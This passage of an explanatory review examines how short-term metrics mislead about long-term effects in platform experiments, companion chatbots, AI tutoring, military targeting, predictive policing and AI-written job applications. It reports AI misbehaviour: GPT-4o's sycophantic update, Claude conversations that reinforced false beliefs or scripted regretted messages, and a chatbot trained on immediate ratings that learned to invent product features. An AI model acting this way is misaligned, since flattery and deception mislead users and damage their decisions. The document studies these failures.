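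Long-term data without an experiment can be even more misleading. Goli and colleagues applied several standard statistical methods to Pandora's ordinary records, as if there had been no random assignment. These methods predicted that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased them, because some listeners paid to avoid the ads.

### Reactions that begin after the early measurement

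Surrogacy assumes that the early results capture everything about the treatment that matters later. This assumption fails when people learn something after the early measurement.

Suppose a platform shows more clickbait to a random half of its users. In the second week, these users average 10.2 visits and the others average 10. Older data suggest that one extra visit in the second week goes with one extra weekly visit six months later, so the surrogate index predicts a gain of 0.2 weekly visits. But the users who see more clickbait gradually learn that the posts disappoint them. Six months later, they average 9 visits a week and the others still average 10, so the true effect is a loss of one weekly visit.

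Athey and colleagues give a formula for the error. If comparability holds:

true effect = predicted effect + average of [g(S, X) × v(S, X)]

Here g(S, X) is the gap in the long-term outcome between people with and without the treatment who had the same background and early results. In the example it is −1.2 visits. The weight v(S, X) depends on how well the early results reveal who had the treatment:

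v(S, X) = ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / [ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))]

ρ(X) (rho) is the chance that a person with background X had the treatment, and ρ(S, X) is the same chance once we also know the early results. In the example, ρ(X) is 0.5. The two groups looked nearly the same in the second week, so ρ(S, X) is also close to 0.5 and the weight is close to 1. The true effect is therefore 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.

If people have not started to react, the early results barely differ between the two groups, so a prediction based on them misses almost all of the later difference.

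*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) extends the method to cases where an unrecorded trait, such as motivation, affects both early and later results. In data from Job Corps, an American training programme, their version came close to the experimental results where the standard index was biased. But they must still assume that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. If it also affects the outcome in another way, researchers can't detect this from the two datasets.

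A company can also break the link between early and later results by trying to raise the early ones. One participant in the workshop gave the example of a team that learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but people who open the app only because of a notification may be no more likely to use it on day 60.

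People can organise as well as learn. Suppose a delivery app tests a new pay formula on half of its drivers. In the first two weeks, each driver decides alone whether to keep working, and hours fall slightly. In the third month, drivers set up a group chat and start refusing badly paid jobs together. Data from before the chat cover only drivers who acted alone, so they can't show how the group will behave. If drivers on the old formula join the refusals, jobs go undelivered in both groups, and even a six-month experiment will underestimate the new formula's effect.

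### Reactions that these experiments miss

Platforms usually assign users to an experiment one at a time, so most of the people around each user are not in the treatment group. This seriously limits what the experiment can show about how a whole population would react. Suppose a video platform tests a clickbait filter on 1 per cent of its viewers. A creator who relies on clickbait loses at most about 1 per cent of their audience and has little reason to change anything. If the platform then applies the filter to everyone, the creator may make better videos, disguise the clickbait or leave. Running the test for longer wouldn't show which, because the creator would still have little reason to react.

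Several platforms have run long tests in which some users get a feed that shows posts mostly in order of time instead of ranking them by predicted interest. In experiments in 2020, such feeds reduced time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, on average over three months. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the platforms' own long-term tests measured only the effects on viewers, not on the people who produce posts or the viewers' friends. Such tests show how a person responds to a different feed while almost everyone else keeps the usual one. Randomly assigning whole communities to one feed or the other would capture more of the reaction.

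Many changes that platforms test are also small. Showing films in a slightly different order gives people little reason to complain, organise or change their habits. Large changes are less likely to reach the long-term data, because teams usually stop an ordinary experiment early if its effect is very large in either direction. So the rarity of reversals among the remaining experiments is weak evidence about a system that decides who gets a loan or a prison sentence.

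Short experiments can also miss people who rarely use the service. Someone who opens an app once a month may not appear in a one-week experiment, and may respond differently from someone who opens it every day.

Finally, these experiments mostly measure the company's own outcomes, such as daily users, time spent and revenue. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking seldom affect satisfaction, well-being or political polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. A company could therefore learn that an early gain in visits lasted for a year, but not whether its users were better off. In the sleep-reminder experiment, a platform that tracked only total use would have counted the extra hours people spent awake as a success.

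## What chatbot users report at once and what happens to them later

Platform experiments seldom show whether users end up better off. Chatbot researchers have studied this more directly by recording what people report right after a conversation, then comparing those reports with the same people's health, choices or skills weeks or months later.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They wanted to vary a single trait, which they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had its own experiences and expresses interest in the user's life.

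A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers before the model produces a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = a + λv

Here a stands for the activations, v for the steering vector and λ (lambda) for the dose. Kirk and colleagues trained v on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, so that adding v made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant one more likely. They randomly assigned each participant a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. They could have given the chatbot written instructions instead, but a user can often undo these by asking it to be friendlier. In tests, such requests barely affected the steered model.

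The table compares people whose chatbot had a positive λ with people whose chatbot had a negative one. The first five rows are in percentage points of the rating scale and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Shrank |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Shrank |
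| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (95% range −0.05 to 0.05) | Measured at the end |
| Social health | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) | Measured at the end |

Mood fell by 0.12 points per session with the warmer chatbots and by 0.04 with the colder ones. If these declines were steady, the mood gain from warmer chatbots, which averaged 2.53 points, shrank from about 3.3 points to about 1.8. The gap in how engaging people found the chatbots also narrowed, because people tired of the warm ones and grew to like the cold ones. An evaluator who tested only first conversations would have been right that people found the warm chatbots more engaging, but would have overestimated their lead almost threefold.

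The ranges for emotional and social health are narrow enough to rule out all but small effects over four weeks. However, both groups used a chatbot, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of chatting itself. To estimate that effect, Kirk and colleagues used a separate study of 1,506 people who had one conversation and answered questions a month later. People who discussed British politics with the chatbot for a month had slightly better emotional health than people who had talked to it once, but people who discussed their own emotional problems did not. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. Within the randomised trial, discussing emotional topics led to slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than discussing politics. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may replace something more useful rather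 than do direct harm.

Liking a chatbot is different from wanting more of it. Participants' sadness at the end of each week rose even as they found the warm chatbots less engaging, though most of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. A single conversation had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, so the increase in that interest in the main trial probably required repeated use.

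At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. The odds of doing so were double those after a single conversation, which implies a rise from about 28 per cent to 44, though Kirk and colleagues describe participants as twice as likely to say goodbye. Averaged across doses, warm chatbots did not receive significantly more goodbyes than cold ones.

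Over the month, 23 per cent of participants grew sadder about parting from their chatbot but liked it less. Random variation in a few weekly ratings would produce many such cases, so the difference between the chatbots is more informative. Warm chatbots led to one extra case for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

People became most attached at a λ of 0.5, and a λ of 1 put them off. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same trait, the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28.

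### Companion chatbots after three weeks and after a year

Unlike Kirk and colleagues, who paid people to use a chatbot, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the Netflix researchers) surveyed people who had already chosen one. The 1,182 participants used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them answered a second survey about 12 months later.

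People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower well-being, even after the researchers controlled for initial well-being. This indirect association was small. Initial use one standard deviation above average was associated with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower, and there was no significant direct association between initial use and later well-being. Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that time with a chatbot displaces time with friends and family.

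The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. A man whose partner leaves him halfway through the year might feel worse, see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more. His answers would fit the displacement theory even if the chatbot had done him no harm.

Another problem is that 63 per cent of participants did not return. About 60 per cent of the original group were no longer active on the recruitment website, which may have had little to do with chatbots. But the people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower well-being than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues used the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning and adjusted for it, but this can't correct for anything that happened after that survey. The study understates the association between sustained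 use and lower well-being if heavy users who became depressed stopped answering surveys, and overstates it if heavy users who found new friends did. The study is therefore evidence that the two tend to go together among the people who stayed, but not that one causes the other.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on relationships. The chatbot group reported wanting company and support more on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. An evaluator who stopped after two weeks would have reported an effect that was no longer detectable a week later.

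Four weeks after the trial, 22 per cent of respondents in the chatbot group said they had kept using Replika, compared with 62 per cent in the games group who said they had kept playing. This is compatible with the growing desire for companionship that Kirk and colleagues found, because they asked about intentions and compared chatbots with each other, whereas Guingrich and Graziano asked what people had done and compared a chatbot with popular games. A warm chatbot can leave people wanting more than a cold one does, even if people are less likely to keep using it than to keep playing a game.

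The trial doesn't contradict the Character.AI survey either. With about 78 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, 15 times the association that Zhang and colleagues found. Its participants also hadn't sought out a companion, and people who do may react differently. Guingrich and Graziano describe a larger trial, by Fang and colleagues, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it for longer were slightly lonelier. But participants chose how long to use it beyond a five-minute minimum, and no group went without a chatbot, so lonelier people may have talked to it more.

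First impressions are a particular problem when researchers give people an unfamiliar chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two converged. A single session would have measured mainly how people react to a chatbot they don't know.

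### High ratings and later regret

Companies can't survey every user a month later, but they collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined whether users give good ratings to conversations that might harm them. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks: that users would come to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements, or let the chatbot make or script personal decisions. It also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as an expression of regret. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations. More than 95 per cent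 of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" from the model would count as agreement with a human's "severe".

Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of false belief, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

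For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over about a year. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Users may have liked these conversations because the chatbot agreed with them. In the summaries, it took their side when they asked questions such as "am I wrong?", and where there was a risk of false belief, it most often agreed with something the user already suspected and seldom invented a falsehood. People may also just like being told what to do. The data can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

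Ratings were much lower when the conversation showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them to write, and many soon regretted it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." But ratings stayed above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. In another group of about 50 cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some ended relationships or lost money. Most still believed the theories. A second rating a week later would probably have caught the regretted messages but missed the conspiracy theories.

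Signs of regretted or otherwise distorted action appeared in 0.018 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270, and signs of an adopted false belief in 0.048 per cent, or about 720. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because they include only people who showed signs of harm in the same conversation. Somebody who regretted a message the next morning and never mentioned it to Claude would not be counted. But classifier errors could also make the figures too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would add about 150 cases.

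Biased ratings do harm on a larger scale if a company trains its next model on them. Developers often do this through a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. The replies it chose were harmful about as often as randomly selected ones. The preference model did not reproduce the bias in the raw ratings, but it did not make harmful replies less common either.

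### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' ratings, and withdrew it within days. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

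| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI chose the positive results over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company had earlier said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

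The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen problems with the model's behaviour and changed its system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and might let volunteers try some models early.

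Little of this episode had to do with delay, though people often cite it as a case of short-term success and long-term failure. The fault was in the replies themselves. Some testers sensed it before the release, and a test for sycophancy could have measured it the same day. A longer A/B test might not have helped, because users who enjoy flattery may go on rating it highly. OpenAI's account contains no data on what happened to people who took the model's advice, so readers can't tell from it how much harm the update did.

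### Asking for ratings in hindsight

One proposed remedy is to collect ratings only after people have seen the consequences of a chatbot's advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared this with the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which evaluators choose between replies straight away and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The difference between the two ratings is:

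immediate rating = average of U over the outcomes the user expects

hindsight rating = average of U over the outcomes a simulator predicts

U is the benefit the user actually gets. A chatbot can raise the first rating by making the user too optimistic, without improving what happens to the user. This optimism can't raise the second rating, because the simulator predicts the outcome of the user's choice without access to what the chatbot said.

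Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, U was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature the user needed. Otherwise, U was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the user paid. For example, if a user paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest one cost $800, U was 0.8.

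Suppose a user wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, and the user buys nothing and gives it three stars (the ratings here are invented). A dishonest chatbot claims that one model has 8K, and the user buys it and gives five stars, even though the purchase leaves them worse off (U = −1). Training on these ratings rewards lying. If the user instead rates the chatbot after the television arrives, the dishonest chatbot gets one star.

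In the experiment, another language model played both the users and the evaluators, and supplied about 10,000 comparisons for training on each task. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the true benefit in the shopping task fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim features that products did not have. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and benefit both rose, and the benefit ended above zero. A study with real people also found that the hindsight version led to better choices and greater satisfaction. Although the researchers trained both versions only on shopping, the hindsight version did better on general tests of truthfulness, while the immediate-rating version did worse than the original model.

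The method needs a simulator that can predict the consequences that matter. In these tasks, the simulator only had to check whether a product had a feature. Predicting whether a year with an AI companion will leave someone lonelier is far harder, and studies of companions don't yet agree. If the simulator wrongly predicted that flattery was harmless, the method would keep rewarding it. Companies could instead ask real users to reconsider their ratings, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues did with eight people. But they would have to wait for the consequences, and users who never recognised a mistake would still rate the response highly.

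### Learning with AI and without it

Skill is easier to measure than regret because an examiner can take the chatbot away and set a test. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test at a Turkish secondary school, with nearly 1,000 students according to Knowledge at Wharton. During mathematics practice, some students used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which had guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual materials, such as textbooks. All the students then took an exam without AI.

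| Tool during practice | Practice score compared with the control group | Exam score compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The practice figures come from PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Both the practice and exam figures are relative to the control group's scores. If that group had scored 30 out of 100 both times, students with GPT Base would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and learned less as a result.

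The two effects have opposite signs mainly because the practice score measured what students could do with GPT-4 and the exam measured what they could do without it, rather than because the exam came later. Students might still have shown a gain if they had taken an exam with GPT-4 a year later, and might already have shown a loss if they had taken one without it on the first afternoon. The practice scores were also a poor surrogate for learning, since students with GPT Tutor scored far above the control group in practice but no better in the exam.

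Other studies have found losses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems by how easily AI could solve them and by whether students worked under supervision. It linked generative AI to less time spent on problems and less learning. The study did not randomly assign access to AI, so this result depends on how well the researchers separated AI's effect from other changes in those years. The paper also describes three randomised experiments in which AI help improved performance at first, but people then did worse and gave up sooner when they had to work without it.

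Several trials from 2026 point the other way. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. The researchers counted gains as equivalent if they could show that the difference was less than 0.25 standard deviations (SD). *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using AI to choose each student's practice problems raised scores by 0.15 SD on a written exam taken without AI. The comparison group got problems in a fixed order, so the trial tests a way of ordering problems and can't show what students would have learned without the platform. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, includes a five-week study of physics homework in China that found small effects that could be due to chance,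 and another study that found gains of 0.24 SD in English.

Most of this evidence covers short periods. The paper on personalised tutors cites a review in which 31 of 44 studies of learning lasted eight weeks or less. The strongest contrary result comes from a much longer and larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Its researchers encouraged university teachers to design AI tools for their own courses, and students learned more, as measured by supervised in-person exams. The teachers could refine their tools after seeing how students used them, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would have helped. It is also consistent with the Turkish trial, where the chatbot that gave out answers did harm and the one that teachers had helped to design did not.

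## AI systems that people are subjected to: targeting, policing and hiring

People can't opt out of being watched from the air by an army or patrolled by a police force, the way students and chatbot users can stop using a tool that doesn't help them. They may still hide, move away or fight back. Job applicants can't choose how employers select them either, but they can learn what employers reward and imitate it. Researchers have measured such adaptation closely in hiring, but most of the available figures on targeting and policing don't measure it.

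### What Maven does and what its users report

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to speed up the choice of military targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its two main parts. Computer-vision models, trained on large amounts of drone video, pick out people and vehicles in new footage. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines these detections with other information on a single screen. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, it draws on more than 150 kinds of sensor. Officers use it to propose targets, find a weapon within range, send the order and assess the damage.

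In the best-known success, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps needed 20 people in 2022 for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Some of that reduction may come from other improvements in computers and communications over those nineteen years. An early test in August 2020 had not gone especially well. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top level of military headquarters, had licences for it.

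The numbers were much larger in the 2026 US campaign against Iran. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 13,000 targets struck between 28 February and 6 April, or about 340 a day. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. But 13,000 is the total for the whole campaign, not the number of strikes that Maven supported.

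Both figures are immediate metrics. The first measures how much work the army had to do and the second how many targets it hit, so neither shows whether the targets were the right ones. On the first day of the campaign, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't show whether Maven was used in choosing the target.

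The military has a serious case for these tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that large staffs with careful procedures still made terrible mistakes, such as bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Software doesn't tire, and it may notice a pattern that people miss. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that people will always make the final decision to shoot, but that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. A commander could use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets, and you can't tell which happened by counting staff.

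Faster targeting has consequences that don't depend on anyone's reaction. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units will run out of ammunition quickly unless the army also speeds up resupply. Evaluators would see this shortage in a longer exercise but not in a test of the targeting software alone.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi's analysis compares the two years before its arrival with the two years after. The Intercept published the analysis jointly with Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the first two rows.

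| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that were harmful also rose, but there were only about 9 harmful strikes before and just over 30 after, so chance alone could easily produce such a difference.

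Other changes could explain both increases. In March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Shabibi adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military used more private contractors.

The timing supports these explanations. Purkiss (2018), in *Civilian Casualties*, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven reached Somalia only near the end of that year, so it can't have caused most of this increase. It could still have contributed to later strikes, because one of its purposes is to find more targets faster.

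The accuracy of the early models is weak evidence of whether Maven reduced or increased harm to civilians. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. But developers first trained the models on footage from Somalia, so they may have worked better there. Palantir says that Maven's technology helps to protect civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced harm, but the figures don't show that it increased harm either. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role from the known cases.

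One of those cases is a 2019 attack in Syria, during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected this claim. A test of detection would count finding the vehicle as a success regardless of who was inside. Investigators could have tried that same week to establish who the men were.

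The Somali figures measure harm to civilians, not later reactions to it. Neither they nor the military's figures on staff and targets show whether relatives of the dead joined al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, or whether residents stopped giving information to the government. AI could reduce anger by preventing mistakes or increase it by enabling more strikes. Studies of ordinary drone strikes disagree about blowback, so they can't settle in advance which effect would be larger.

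To measure a reaction to AI-assisted strikes, researchers would have to compare their aftermath with that of similar strikes without AI. Outsiders can't do this while the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI. Even the harm has become harder to measure. US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026, but DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, reports that the command stopped publishing estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025.

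### How patrols create the records that direct later patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how predictive policing software can keep sending patrols to the same district. They studied PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other American cities were then using. It assumes that crimes resemble earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. The predicted rate of crime in an area on day t is:

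λ(t) = μ + sum over past crimes of θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ (mu) is the area's background rate and tᵢ is the day of an earlier crime. θ (theta) is the expected number of further crimes each crime leads to, and ω (omega) is how fast this effect fades. If θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.1, a burglary adds 0.05 expected crimes a day at first and about half that after a week.

PredPol can use only recorded crimes. Residents report some of these, and officers discover others because the software sent them to the area. Ensign and colleagues studied the effect of the discovered crimes with a simple model of two districts, in which the number of patrols each district gets depends on its share of the records.

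Suppose a city divides 100 patrols a day between two districts in proportion to their recorded crimes, and each patrol has a 10 per cent chance of recording a crime in either district. Because of past patrols, district A starts with 60 records and district B with 40. On the first day, the 60 patrols in A record 6 crimes and the 40 in B record 4. The totals are now 66 and 44, so A still has 60 per cent of the records and gets the same share of patrols the next day. An analyst who checked the predictions against new records would find them accurate, even though the districts have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues proved that in this case the final division of patrols depends only on the initial records and luck.

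When crime differs slightly between two districts, patrols can come to differ by much more. Suppose a patrol records a crime 10 per cent of the time in district A and 11 per cent in district B, so B has 52 per cent of the crime. Each district starts with 50 records. The table shows B's share of the patrols, leaving out chance variation.

| | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Software keeps every record | 59% | 64% |
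| Each record has a 1 in 180 chance of being deleted each day | 61% | 90% |

Ensign and colleagues proved that software that keeps every record eventually sends all the patrols to B. In this example the shift is very slow, and B still has less than 70 per cent of the patrols after a century. Deleting old records makes the distortion grow faster, since recent patrols then account for more of the data. In their simulations, PredPol similarly used only the previous 180 days of records.

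They also ran the two-district model with data from Oakland, California, treating estimates of drug use from public-health surveys as the true amount of crime. Of the two areas with the most police records, the first should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent all the patrols there. When it gave equal weight to residents' reports, the error was much smaller, and their formula gives the first area about 60 per cent. That figure assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, which they often don't.

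Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that discards more of the records from places with more patrols. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one district, it discards 90 per cent of the crimes recorded there and 10 per cent of those recorded in the other. If the districts have equal crime rates and 100 patrols record 9 crimes in the first and 1 in the second, the correction leaves 0.9 in each. With the correction, both the simple model and PredPol came close to the true division of crime in simulations, although PredPol's results remained noisy.

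Nobody in this model reacts to the patrols, but real residents might, and that could change the result. If people in a heavily patrolled district began to distrust the police and stopped reporting crimes, the software would lose the reports that limit the feedback. Offenders might also move to the other district, which would make the original prediction wrong.

Mohler and colleagues, who included PredPol's developers, published randomised field trials of predictive policing software in 2015. In Los Angeles, officers received the software's map on some days and a human analyst's map on others, chosen at random. Patrols that used the software's predictions were associated with an average of 7.4 per cent less crime. This is good evidence of a short-term benefit, but the design could not detect a slow reaction. Both maps covered the same police divisions, so if residents gradually lost trust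 in the police, this would have affected both kinds of day and the comparison would not have shown it. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

Economists have measured adaptation far more closely in hiring. A cover letter that takes effort to write can signal an ability that employers can't see directly, but only if able applicants are more likely to send one. Suppose 80 of 100 able applicants and 20 of 100 weaker ones write a letter tailored to the job. An employer who picks an applicant with a tailored letter has an 80 per cent chance of getting an able worker. If AI raises the numbers to 95 and 90, the chance falls to 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for picking at random.

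Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this change on Freelancer.com, where employers advertise short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the website added its own tool that could write a proposal in one click.

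The researchers had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, giving most weight to signs that the worker had read the advertisement and understood the task. A proposal copied almost entirely from another got no credit for tailoring. They also estimated effort by measuring how long each worker took to apply after opening the advertisement.

| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
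| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a better-tailored proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star result from 3 more points, among workers hired | 5 percentage points | None |

"Better-tailored" in the table means one standard deviation above average. Scores varied more in the later period, so a standard deviation covered more points. The effect of a single point on an employer's choice fell by almost two-thirds.

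The timing also suggests that AI was responsible. Before ChatGPT, among applications employers probably looked at, scoring 3 points higher went with a 30 to 40 per cent better chance of being hired. This advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT came out and fell to about 10 per cent after the website introduced its own tool. Galdin and Silbert tracked the advantage in two-month windows, so they could see employers adjust within months.

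Employers had good reason to adjust, because effort still predicted good work but they could no longer see it in the writing. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually got a higher score, and those who made more effort were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took longer scored lower, but the average score was 11.9.

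The usual measures of the website's success hardly changed. Employers hired someone for nearly as many jobs as before (97 per cent of the earlier rate), and workers completed nearly as many of the jobs they won (99 per cent). An evaluator who tracked only these measures would have missed the change in how employers chose whom to hire.

To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals give no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, partly because more able workers tended to need higher pay and could not underbid others. Employers as a group lost nothing, since lower wages made up for hiring less able people. The actual shift was probably smaller, because employers in the real market still gave proposals some weight.

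The same AI tool could look successful in a study of its users. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com and found that workers with access to the tool wrote better-tailored letters and were more likely to hear back from employers. Weaker writers improved the most. These findings are compatible with Galdin and Silbert's results, because a tool that makes everyone's letters less informative can still give a worker an advantage over rivals. The advantage should shrink as more rivals use the tool.

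Other research shows that the effect depends on the setting. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get applicants more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that matter less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they gave more weight to excellent letters written by people. The economist Bo Cowgill, interviewed in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that AI can make signals more or less informative. For example, if the most able applicants also get the most out of AI, letters could reveal more about ability.

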